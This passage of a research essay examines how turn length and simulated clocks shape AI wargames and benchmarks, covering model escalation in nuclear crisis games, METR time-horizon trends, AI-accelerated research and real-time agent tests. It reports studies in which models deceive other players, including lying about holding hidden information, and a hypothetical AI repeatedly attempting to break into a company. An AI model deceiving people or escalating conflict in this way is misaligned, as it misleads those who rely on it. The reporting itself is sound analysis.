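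The fairest test would compare the same scenario with and without a deadline, and Payne seems to have run some scenarios both ways. He mentions that GPT-5.2 avoided escalation in early rounds of First Strike without an enforced deadline, despite instructions that survival required striking first. His notes also quote moves from turn 40 of a minerals game and turn 18 of a Standoff game, both past those scenarios' turn limits. But his list of open-ended games includes none of these scenarios, and he doesn't compare their results side by side.

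If GPT-5.2 held back in First Strike until Payne enforced the deadline, that supports his explanation better than the main comparison does. Together with the model's reasoning in the minerals game, this behavior makes it likely that deadlines contributed to GPT-5.2's escalation, though how much is still unknown.

Payne suspects that training had taught GPT-5.2 to avoid conflict unless the pressure was very high. Companies often train models on human ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer peaceful ones. He acknowledges that he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. Whether or not he is right, he advises evaluators to test models both with and without a deadline, because a model that looks safe without one may behave very differently with one.

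### Escalation without a change of deadline

Language models had escalated in wargames before Payne's tournament. In an early study, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of those models escalated, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern, and that some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) then compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they responded differently when the scenario changed. The models in both studies are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

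A 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online publication about defence and strategy, describes a game that its writers ran expecting similar escalation. Two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, faced a crisis over a long-standing border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and could describe any move they liked. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The writers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without any demonstrations.

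The third version gave Red an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and this time the players used nuclear weapons. The writers suggest that escalation may depend more on the objectives a game gives its players than on the models' own tendencies. The rival explanation, which they attribute to Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, is that models learn from a body of writing on nuclear strategy that covers coercion far more than backing down.

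The evidence for either explanation is thin. The writers ran each of the three versions only a few times, and they say they can't distinguish between the two explanations from these runs. Unlike their game, Payne's gave players stakes and a menu of actions, and the writers don't know which difference mattered.

Still, these runs suggest another way to read Payne's results, because a prompt like "hold more territory by turn 15" sets an objective as well as a deadline. If an objective was enough to make Red use nuclear weapons, it might also explain some of GPT-5.2's change. It can't fully explain escalation in every model, since Claude escalated just as far in Payne's open-ended games, where the prompts set no such target.

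Wording can affect how often models escalate even when there is no game to win. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, single multiple-choice questions about what a state should do, with no later turns and no opponent. In the questions about escalation, they sometimes added a sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger and another raising a nuclear strike as a possible response. Three of the eight models then chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often. Payne's First Strike and Regime Survival prompts contain much the same combination, so some of the escalation in those games could have come from the wording.

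Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in a random order. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. A game contains many such decisions, and each affects the next, so two games with identical rules could easily end differently. GPT-5.2 played each of Payne's deadline scenarios only twice. In each of First Strike and Regime Survival, it won one game and lost the other.

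## When do turns misrepresent fast AI development?

A turn is too long if players would have made important decisions before it ended. Designers can estimate how many decisions a turn leaves out by comparing its length with the reaction time of the fastest actor. To estimate how different the world will be when players next decide, they can compare the turn's length with the doubling time of whatever is changing. At the recent pace of AI progress, one-month turns do fairly well by both comparisons, three-month turns do worse and two-year turns do badly. If AI sped up AI research many times over, even one-month turns would be far too long.

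### Growth within a turn

A quantity that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in a turn of T months. One measure of AI capability has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 1.2 in a one-month turn, about 1.7 in a three-month turn and 64 in a two-year turn.

A designer who wants the measure to grow by no more than about 20% between decisions needs turns no longer than roughly a quarter of the doubling time. A turn could then last one month if the doubling time is four months, but only about two weeks if it falls to two months. The 20% limit is the designer's choice, since no particular amount of growth makes a turn too long.

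Growth during a turn matters less if nobody could have acted on it. A licensing law that takes 25 months to pass and implement would arrive after 76-fold growth, however long the turns are. If that law were the government's only possible response, a two-year turn would leave out almost nothing the government could have done. But if the president can issue an emergency order within a week, the same turn leaves out about a hundred chances to act.

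Turns can also be too long when nothing is growing quickly. The American and Soviet arsenals hardly changed during the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis, but Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged threats and offers throughout. A game with two-week turns would have skipped the negotiation that ended the crisis.

### Rates that go out of date

Some games also get the amount of growth wrong. Suppose a facilitator works out how fast AI is improving at the start of a turn, then adds that same amount of progress every month until the turn ends. With a doubling time of four months, the initial rate is ln 2 ÷ 4, or about 17.3% of the starting level per month. Over 24 months, that adds 416%, so the facilitator announces that AI has become about 5.2 times as capable. The correct figure is 64 times, because each month's growth builds on the level already reached.

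Shorter turns reduce the error because the facilitator updates the rate more often.

| Turn length | Updates in two years | Calculated growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 1 | 5.2 times |
| One year | 2 | 9.5 times |
| Six months | 4 | 17 times |
| Three months | 8 | 28 times |
| One month | 24 | 46 times |
| No turns (continuous growth) | – | 64 times |

Even monthly updates miss more than a quarter of the final level.

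The rules of the wargame Intelligence Rising delay the benefits of added research capacity. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, companies often favour projects that will increase their research capacity, but this doesn't improve their dice rolls until the next turn. Progress can therefore speed up further progress only once per turn, or every two game years. The designers can compensate by making each success count for more.

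A facilitator can also avoid the error by using the growth formula, or by reading the level of AI from a script, as in the AI Futures exercise. This corrects the number, but players still miss the decisions they could have made during the turn. If AI systems can do one-hour tasks at the start of a two-year turn and 64-hour tasks at the end, players can't respond to the systems in between that could do four-hour or 16-hour tasks.

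Designers of military simulations face the same choice of clock. A program with fixed time steps updates everything at regular intervals, while an event-driven program jumps to the next event, whether it is a second or an hour away. To study how the clock affects simulated agents' behavior, Al Rowaei, Buss and Lieberman (2011) built simple combat scenarios in two modelling packages, one for each kind of clock, in *The effects of time advance mechanism on simple agent behaviors*. They note that many combat models use fixed steps. Alrowaie (2011) also compared the two kinds of clock in a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The effect of time-advance mechanism in modeling and simulation*.

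How a simulation handles time can change its outcome. Suppose two tanks spot each other, and each would destroy the other with its first shot. One is ready to fire after 10 seconds and the other after 12. In an event-driven program, the faster tank fires first and survives. In a program that uses 15-second steps and resolves all shots within a step together, both tanks are destroyed.

Long turns can create the same kind of false tie in an AI race. If one lab completes an advanced system six months before another, there is a 75% chance that both dates fall within the same two-year turn. The labs then tie in the game, although AI capability could have grown 2.8-fold between the two dates. With turns of six months or less, the labs would always finish in different turns. Long turns may explain some of the final-turn ties in Intelligence Rising, while others come from shared breakthroughs or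 theft.

### How fast is AI improving?

The four-month doubling time comes from METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI agent on every task six times and fits a curve to the results. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks take a human expert, not how long the agent works.

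Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period and the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) published results from a larger set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The table applies the growth formula to METR's estimates from the old and new sets.

| Period and task set | Doubling time | Growth in one month | Growth in three months | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, old set | About 7 months | 1.10 times | 1.35 times | 11 times |
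| Since 2023, old set | 165 days | 1.14 times | 1.47 times | 22 times |
| Since 2023, new set | 131 days | 1.17 times | 1.62 times | 48 times |
| Since 2024, new set | 89 days | 1.27 times | 2.04 times | About 300 times |

The choice of estimate makes little difference to a one-month turn, but in a two-year turn the highest figure is about 27 times the lowest. Designers who use long turns therefore need a much more accurate forecast, and their players have fewer chances to respond if it is wrong.

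The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty about human completion times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out of the growth formula. But a 10% error in a four-month doubling time would change two-year growth from 64 times to as little as 44 or as much as 102 times.

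ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that might change the doubling time. METR also measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Since May 2026, it has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. Statistical modeling choices also affect the results, though some effects are modest. For example, METR (2026) found in March that capping task lengths at eight hours lowered the 50% horizons by 10–15%.

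It is less clear whether AI is improving as fast at other kinds of work. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on work whose results are harder to check.

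In its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR tested some of that harder-to-check work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

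In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that METR's trend misrepresents progress on real work. He reports that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. If abilities at real work doubled only once a year, a three-month turn would contain as much growth as a one-month turn does at METR's pace, and a two-year turn would contain fourfold growth instead of 64-fold. Players would still have to respond to a large change with one round of decisions, but long turns would be much easier to justify.

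### Longer tasks don't mean equally greater power

A country whose AI has a 32-hour horizon isn't twice as powerful as a rival whose AI has a 16-hour horizon. It may have the same number of chips, soldiers and allies as before. But a small improvement might let an AI system break into a military network for the first time, which could shift the balance of power at once.

Tasks don't get harder for AI in proportion to how long they take humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about two and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has equal steps in the way a temperature scale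 does, so no chart can establish how much better one system is than another.

Designers should therefore apply the growth formula to what their game is about. For a game about cyberattacks, they might need the doubling time of hacking ability, while for a game about the military balance, they might need to know how quickly armed forces can put new AI to use. A three-month turn could be too long for the cyber game and unnecessarily short for the military one. If a facilitator raises a country's military power 64-fold because its AI's time horizon grew that much, players will learn little about real AI competition from the resulting war.

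### When AI speeds up AI research

The growth formula assumes a constant doubling time, but AI could shorten it by doing some of the research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict as much progress within months as many years would bring at the current rate.

*AI 2027* assumes that, late in its scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic progress (the discovery of better ways to build and train AI) about 50-fold. One month then contains 50 months of algorithmic progress at the old pace, or just over four years' worth. Players would have to absorb about twice as much of this progress in a one-month turn as they did in a two-year turn before the speed-up. The supply of chips wouldn't grow 50 times as fast, so overall AI capability might not either.

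Each turn would have to cover about 15 hours to contain no more algorithmic progress than a month did at the old pace. At 30 minutes of play per turn, one month of game time would then take 25 hours to play. Organisers therefore have a practical reason to keep using longer turns, but longer turns mean that players barely experience the period that the scenario treats as most important.

The largest arithmetic error may come when the speed-up is just beginning. Suppose a turn covers January to March, and AI doesn't speed up a lab's research in January but makes it twice as fast as the old pace in February and four times as fast in March. The lab makes as much progress in that turn as it would have made in seven months at the old pace (1 + 2 + 4). A facilitator who uses January's rate for the whole turn credits it with only three.

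The AI Futures exercise avoids this error because the scenario sets the pace of AI development. Adler describes how the AI character he played became more capable each round, including at training even more powerful AI. But the other players can't respond to a warning sign halfway through a round unless the facilitator lets them.

AI may already be speeding up real AI progress, though by far less than 50-fold. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how AI affects Anthropic's research, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (computing power)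 didn't explain the change, and attributed most of it to AI.

At that rate, a three-month turn contains nearly six months of progress at the old pace, and a two-year turn contains almost four years. If the true figure is within METR's interval, the two-year turn contains between 3 and 5.6 years.

In METR's informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Individual productivity isn't the same as a company's overall progress, and the 1.9 figure also covers months when staff had weaker models. A facilitator who used the staff's estimate to set the game's pace would put more than six times as much progress into each turn as the benchmark scores support.

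Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), some critics also question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. The finding is a good reason to test a game with a twofold speed-up, but it is a weak basis for choosing one exact pace.

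### Equal turns for unequal actors

Most exercises give every player the same number of turns, even if the actors they represent work at very different speeds. Suppose an AI lab can change its plans every week, while a government needs three months to agree on a response. In three months, the lab could make 13 decisions and the government one. If the game uses three-month turns, each makes one decision per turn, and the lab loses most of its speed advantage.

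Weekly turns instead give the government 13 decisions in the time it could really make only one. Monthly turns give the lab about a quarter as many decisions as it should have, and the government three times as many. No turn length fits both if each can make a new decision every turn.

The decisions that turns leave out matter most when an actor can learn from each attempt. Suppose an AI system tries to break into a company once a week, with a 10% chance of success each time. Over 13 weeks, its chance of getting in at least once is about 75%. If the facilitator allows only one attempt per three-month turn, with the same odds, that chance falls to 10%.

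The facilitator could instead roll once with a 75% chance of success. This gives the attacker the right odds if nobody reacts, but it leaves no chance for the defender to notice the third failed attempt and close the weak point, or for the attacker to learn from its failures and improve its odds each week.

AI systems will probably be faster than people at many kinds of work. METR reports that agents are typically several times as fast as humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they need fewer steps. But those tasks are self-contained. An AI system that drafts a treaty in five minutes has to wait for the Chinese government to answer, and one that designs an experiment in an hour may wait weeks for enough computing power to run it. A system that works ten times as fast therefore shouldn't automatically get ten times as many turns.

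Human players also limit how well a game can represent fast AI development. Adler's character was supposed to become superintelligent, but he writes that his plans were probably all worse than those a real superintelligence could devise. If the character thought 50 times as fast as a person, a one-month round would give it about four years of thinking, while Adler had the same 30 minutes as the player representing the US president. Extra turns would let him act more often but wouldn't make him smarter. When language models play these roles, the game's designers have to decide how much simulated time the models' thinking takes.

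### Some things really do come in steps

Turns can be realistic when the important changes happen at fixed times. The US government's budget year starts in October, so an agency can't spend next year's money in June, no matter how quickly its officials think. Presidential elections come every four years. A company can't use chips before they arrive, and it may have to wait months for a training run to produce a finished model.

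The growth formula can exaggerate how much growth a turn hides when AI improves through separate releases. Suppose a company releases a model every four months, each twice as capable as the last. The public version doesn't improve between releases, so four-month turns that end on release days wouldn't hide any growth in what the public can use. If the same turns ended two months after each release, players would always hear about a new model two months late.

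The steps inside an AI company can be much shorter, though. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August–September and September–October 2026. That is roughly one every month or two, so a two-year turn could contain a dozen or more. The company's researchers can use each new model before the public hears of it, and engineers can test a model before its training ends.

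Turns can also put events on the wrong dates. A game with one turn per budget year will date the budget correctly, but it may move a November election or a March chip delivery to the following October. People also keep making decisions between these events. Congress may fund an agency once a year, but the agency can change how it uses the money in any month.

Defenders of long turns can also cite Intelligence Rising's record. Its designers drew up the technology tree at workshops in 2019 and 2020 and deliberately made the game's pace faster than their median estimates. The faster pace proved closer to real events.

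This supports including surprisingly fast progress in an exercise, even when it is unlikely according to most forecasts. A game based on the designers' median estimates would have prepared its players for slower progress than actually occurred. But the designers are judging their own game, and they don't score its technologies against dated events. They also acknowledge that it gave start-ups too small a role and that they hadn't specifically anticipated the release of ChatGPT.

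A game can get the pace right and still give players too few decisions. Even if the technologies in Intelligence Rising exactly matched those that existed two years later, the game could still leave out everything that governments might have done in between. The problem has grown since the designers chose the length of their turns. During a two-year turn, the length of tasks AI can do grows 11-fold at METR's doubling time for 2019–2025, and 64-fold if it doubles every four months.

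### Which questions tolerate long turns?

Long turns suit questions about slow changes, such as how alliances develop over a decade, but not questions about who acts first or whether someone can respond in time. The table gives a rough upper limit on turn length for five questions, using the examples above and the earlier case of thieves who need four months to use a stolen model.

| Question | What limits the turn | Longest suitable turn |
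|---|---|---|
| Do US presidential elections disrupt AI treaties? | An election every four years | Two years |
| Which of two labs, six months apart, finishes first? | The six-month lead | Six months |
| Can a government respond to the theft before the thieves use the model? | Four months to hear of the theft and respond | Two months |
| How do officials adapt as AI capability doubles every four months? | About 20% growth between decisions | One month |
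| Could officials steer research that AI has sped up 50-fold? | The same growth between decisions, at the faster pace | About 15 hours |

These limits concern only how a game represents time. Players in a game with two-year turns can still misjudge how elections affect treaties if, for example, they don't know much about American politics.

Several findings from Intelligence Rising pass this test. Its facilitators report that disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan and led China to seize the island's chip factories. Replacing these factories takes years, so two-year turns can represent the lasting effects of losing them, but not the days in which leaders would decide whether to fight.

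The runner-up's late attacks are weaker evidence because a two-year turn leaves out the months in which a real government might try threats, offers and sabotage before considering war.

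## What changes when the players are language models?

Language-model simulations commonly wait for every model to finish before anything changes in the simulated world, so a model can think for as long as its settings allow without using game time. When researchers let the clock run while models think, scores usually fall sharply and the rankings can change. But a running clock can favour whichever model runs on the fastest servers.

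### Four clocks

Suppose a program gives a model a prompt in which the model leads a country, the time is 9:00 on 3 March, and a rival's ultimatum expires at 10:00. The model takes 90 seconds to generate 6,000 tokens of reasoning and order the navy to go on alert. The program then sets the simulated time to 10:00 and starts the next turn.

This simulation has four clocks. In one turn, the simulated time in the prompt has advanced by an hour, the turn counter by one, the token count by 6,000 and the real clock by 90 seconds. Only the designer's rules connect them. If the model had generated 600 tokens in nine seconds, the next turn would still have started at 10:00 in the simulation.

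People in a half-hour round use up playing time as they talk. The model in this example loses nothing by thinking longer, so telling it "you have one hour" puts it under no time pressure. To create that pressure, the program would have to count the model's thinking as playing time, for example by moving the game clock forward with every token.

The sentence can still affect what the model chooses, because the model responds to its prompt. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in Payne's deadline games than in his open-ended ones. But Payne counted those deadlines in turns, so a model could reason at length without bringing a turn-15 deadline any closer. His games could show how models behave when they know a deadline is coming, but not whether they can decide in time.

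Even when thinking does use up time, a model may not adjust to it. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game of gomoku, a board game similar to noughts and crosses, in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had ten seconds per move. The model mentioned the deadline in its reasoning but kept rechecking coordinates and ran out of time, taking 12.5 seconds over its first move.

### A loop that waits and a loop that doesn't

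Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, set out the difference between the two kinds of environment as a pair of short algorithms. The synchronous one repeats four steps:

1. The program gives the model the current state of the world and the history so far.
2. The model reasons and chooses an action, and the program waits until it has finished.
3. The program works out the next state from the current state and the action.
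4. The program adds the reasoning, the action and the new state to the history.

The real-time algorithm changes the second step. The program requests an action from the model, waits for a fixed interval and then applies the action if it is ready. Otherwise, the program applies a null action, so the world moves on without the model having acted. If the interval is long enough, an action is always ready and the two algorithms give the same result.

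Schneider and colleagues measure the interval in tokens. Suppose each interval is 200 tokens and stands for one day, and a model playing a government needs 500 tokens to decide on a blockade. No action is ready after 200 or 400 tokens, so the government does nothing for two days, and its order takes effect at the end of the third.

Some programs give a language model new observations only after it has acted. If the model is playing a government and a rival offers a truce on the second day, the model may still be reasoning about the first day's situation and order a blockade that may no longer make sense. Schneider and colleagues call this the stale state problem. Their method inserts each new observation while the model is still reasoning, which gives it a chance to change course.

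One study tested several training methods on the video games Frogger and Snake, using a small model with four billion parameters. In one Frogger task, which the model hadn't seen in training, it had to cross a busy road and come back. The table shows how often each version won.

| Tokens between updates | Trained with a clock that waits | Trained to answer within every interval | Trained with the new method |
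|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 49.2% | 97.2% | 94.6% |
| 200 | 8.0% | 27.8% | 91.8% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 27.3% | 88.3% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 24.2% | 69.3% |

The version trained with a waiting clock lost only when cars hit it while it was still thinking, never because it made a bad move. The version that had to answer within every interval always acted in time, but at 50 tokens it made a fatal mistake in about three-quarters of its games. The new method trains the model with a running clock that gradually speeds up. At 400 tokens, this version did slightly worse than the one that had to answer within every interval. At 200 tokens or fewer, it lost far fewer games than either alternative, counting losses from both slowness and bad moves. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether this would hold for larger models or outside two-dimensional games.

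A model that fails to act in a crisis simulation can look as if it chose not to, whereas in Frogger the same failure leads to an obvious loss. If a government doesn't answer an ultimatum, the other players might take its silence for defiance, and if it doesn't use its nuclear weapons, an evaluator might credit it with restraint. A simulation that measures only escalation would rate a model as peaceful even if it was just too slow to launch its weapons.

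### What a running clock does to scores

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on everyday tasks in a simulated smartphone. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab, then has to order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. By default, the phone's clock keeps running while the model generates its answer, but in "instant" mode it doesn't.

Removing the delay reversed the ranking of two leading models on the time-sensitive tasks. With the clock running, Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in 8.1% of them and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, succeeded in none. In instant mode, without the delay, Claude succeeded in 26.7% and GPT-5 in 34.4%.

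More reasoning also helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Moving GPT-5 from minimal to high reasoning raised its score from 31.9% to 69.2% on tasks that mainly required a long series of correct actions. On the time-sensitive tasks, with the clock running, its score fell from 5.2% to zero. These scores are out of date because the models are from 2025, but the same trade-off applies to newer models.

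In *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026), models play Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes, a video game about defusing a bomb. Only one player can see the bomb and only the other has the manual, so they have to talk. In the running version, the bomb's timer counts down in real time while the models write. In the paused version, each turn by the player handling the bomb takes three seconds off the timer, however long the models think.

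| Success on bombs with one puzzle | Running clock | Paused clock |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.5% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5 (27B) | 7.3% | 10.9% |
| InternVL 3.5 (38B) | 4.5% | 12.7% |

Gemini did best of the five models when the clock was running, but well below Claude and GPT-5.2 when it was paused. Each model attempted 110 single-puzzle bombs per version, so Gemini's narrow lead with the clock running could be luck, but the gap with the clock paused is much larger.

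Most of the failures had causes besides slowness. On harder bombs with three or four puzzles, the models defused none of 50 with the clock running and only two with it paused. Ten pairs of people defused an average of 2.8 out of ten in real time, although they could speak while the models had to type.

Pausing the clock also changed how models failed. In the running version of the harder missions, GPT-5.2 usually ran out of time, and only 10% of its failures came from making too many mistakes, compared with 67% in the paused version. GPT-5.2 would often have got the answer wrong even with more time, but an observer who saw only the running version might conclude that more time was what it needed.

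The running clock also affected the experiment's design. In early trials, models often used more than 4,000 reasoning tokens before responding, which took about a minute, so Parekh and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for every model. Designers of a policy simulation with a running clock might have to do the same. They would then be testing a different version of the model from the one people use for difficult decisions.

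Real-Time Reasoning Gym, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2026, measures time by the number of tokens a model generates. According to Schneider and colleagues, the models tested in it struggled with simple games even under mild time pressure. In Wen and colleagues' remedy, AgileThinker, one process keeps reasoning while another uses its unfinished reasoning to choose quick actions. When Schneider and colleagues applied AgileThinker to their small model, it performed better under heavy time pressure than the version trained with a waiting clock. But on unfamiliar tasks, both averaged only 18% of the available reward.

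### Tokens or seconds?

Realtime-Bench lets researchers compare three clocks on the same 50 tasks, which include winning an online auction and steering a snake towards apples. A wall clock moves the task forward by the number of real seconds the model takes. A paused clock stops while the model thinks, then moves forward one second after the model acts. A token clock moves forward one simulated second for every 64 tokens the model generates, including its reasoning.

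If a model generates n tokens, its action takes effect n/64 simulated seconds after the observation it responds to. A 320-token response takes effect five simulated seconds after the observation, whether the servers took two real seconds or 20 to produce it. The table shows success rates at low reasoning effort, using the first of three wall-clock runs.

| | Paused clock | Token clock | Wall clock |
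|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Kimi K3 | 60% | 24% | 18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 34% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 22% | 2% | 6% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 16% | 22% | 16% |

The last two models are designed for fast live interaction. GPT-Realtime-2 did far worse than GPT-5.6 Sol with the clock paused but matched it with the wall clock, because its speed made up for its weaker play. GPT-Realtime-2 averaged 1.6 seconds per decision, compared with 4.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The token clock reduced its speed advantage.

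With only 50 tasks, each extra success adds two percentage points, so a small gap between scores is weak evidence of a real difference. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16%, 14% and 24% in its three wall-clock runs at this setting. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Tang and colleagues tested only with the wall clock, had the best single run at 44%.

Wall-clock timing tests whether an AI system would respond in time as it runs today. But the results depend on how busy the provider's servers are, so the same model could do worse next week if more people are using it. Froger and colleagues partly avoid this problem by leaving out delays caused by outages and usage limits.

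A token clock makes results easier to reproduce, but the designer has to choose how many tokens count as a second. Tang and colleagues varied the rate from 32 to 128. At 64 tokens a second, Kimi K3 scored 24% and GPT-5.6 Sol 34%. At 128, Kimi K3 rose to 58% while GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 32%. Neither rate is the true one, so the token clock can't show which model is better under time pressure in general.

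The two clocks can also give very different times for the same response. In the gomoku game, Gemini generated 1,501 tokens in 12.5 seconds, or about 120 a second. A token clock set to 64 tokens a second would have counted 23.5 seconds, almost twice the actual time.

A token clock advances game time for the text a model generates but not for the text it reads, so a model playing a president could read a hundred-page intelligence report in no game time. The clock also counts all tokens equally, although different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

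More reasoning improved all six models when the clock was paused, but had mixed effects when the clock ran as they thought. With the token clock, high effort lowered Claude Opus 5 from 44% to 30% and raised Kimi K3 from 24% to 36%. A designer can't assume that the best reasoning setting for a turn-based simulation will also be best when the clock keeps running.

Faster models failed in other ways. Tang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to classify the failures in all the wall-clock runs. Three models with no adjustable reasoning setting almost never failed by thinking for too long, but about a quarter of their failures came from acting when they should have waited, or waiting when they should have acted. For models at high reasoning effort, that share was about a tenth. In a crisis, a fast model might respond in time to a warning it should have checked first.

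### Slower models get fewer turns

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone et al., 2026) shows how a running clock can affect negotiations between models. In its game, four models choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to a model that doesn't have to share, and the fourth is a "death room" that costs points. Only one model knows which room that is. The models have 35 seconds to talk, then another 35 in which they can keep talking and vote for a room, and the game doesn't pause while they respond.

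The fastest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, typically took 2.4 seconds to respond and used 13 turns per game. The slowest, Grok 4.6, took 8.7 seconds and used four. Both played by the same rules, but Terra had about three times as many chances to propose a plan, answer an objection or notice that someone had changed their mind.

The researchers accepted votes for up to 45 seconds after the announced deadline, without telling the models. Otherwise, some slow models would have been counted as refusing to take part. But the extra time didn't give slow models more influence over the earlier discussion.

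A model's messages may also reach the other players too late to matter. Claude Opus 5 was among the most assertive of the eight models when judged by what it wrote, but close to the middle when judged by what the other players received. Speed explains only part of this difference, because the platform also cut off long messages. An evaluator who reads only a model's own output could overestimate how much it led the group.

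Slowness might also explain the differences in honesty. Terra was the most honest model and deceived the others in only 6% of its games as the informed player. Grok deceived them in every game it played in that role, most often by keeping quiet or going along with a plan that put someone in the death room. It had only four turns, so it had few chances to warn anyone.

But Grok also lied when it did speak. In another version of the game, all the players knew that one of them had the information, though not which one. The informed player made false statements in 42 games, nearly always by denying that it knew, and Grok was the informed player in 28 of them. Casey and colleagues found only a weak link between speed and how games ended. As an uninformed player, the slowest model entered the death room in 39% of its games, the fastest in 33% and the second-fastest in 25%. They conclude that speed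 can't account for their main results, though separating its effect from that of strategy would require comparing faster and slower games by the same model.

A change to a model's training can also change its speed. In a separate experiment, the researchers compared an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, with a version given extra training in honesty. The extra training cut deception from 86% of games to 6%, but the way they ran the new version also slowed its text generation by about a third. The new version averaged 5.2 decisions per game, compared with 7.8 for the original. In 15 of its 49 games, its vote arrived after the official deadline and counted only because of the extra 45 seconds.

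Slowness probably didn't cause the improvement in honesty, because another method eliminated deception while leaving the model with 7.0 decisions per game. But it might explain why the other players questioned the slower model's warnings 37% of the time, compared with 4% under the other method. Casey and colleagues point out that these warnings were shorter, but the slower model also had fewer chances to answer doubts. Researchers who test a safer version of a model in a policy simulation could likewise mistake a change in speed for a change in diplomatic skill.

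### Who acts first within a step?

If the program waits for every model to respond, faster models gain no advantage, but it still has to decide the order in which actions take effect. Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, gives this job to a "game master", a role modelled on the storyteller in Dungeons & Dragons. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) explains that agents describe their intended actions in ordinary language, and the game master then decides what happens, settles conflicts between those actions and moves the clock forward.

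Suppose two AI labs want the last 10,000 chips available this quarter. If the labs act one after another, the first buys the chips. The second sees that they are gone and asks its government for help instead. If the program always uses the same order, the same lab gets first choice every quarter, and a designer might mistake that advantage for better strategy. A random order treats the labs equally on average, but luck can still decide a single game.

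If the labs act simultaneously, both try to buy the chips and the game master has to choose between them. A language model in that role may not be impartial. Casey and colleagues cite research in which language models acting as judges changed their verdicts when the order of the candidates changed. The lab whose action comes first in the game master's prompt could have an advantage that has no basis in the rules or the scenario.

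A program can also use a quasi-simultaneous arrangement, in which both labs decide from the same information but the game master carries out their actions one at a time. The first lab gets the chips. The second can't adapt, so it wastes its turn on a purchase that is no longer possible. On Huberman and Glance's grid, letting players update one at a time instead of together was enough to eliminate cooperation, so a designer shouldn't treat the order as a technical detail.

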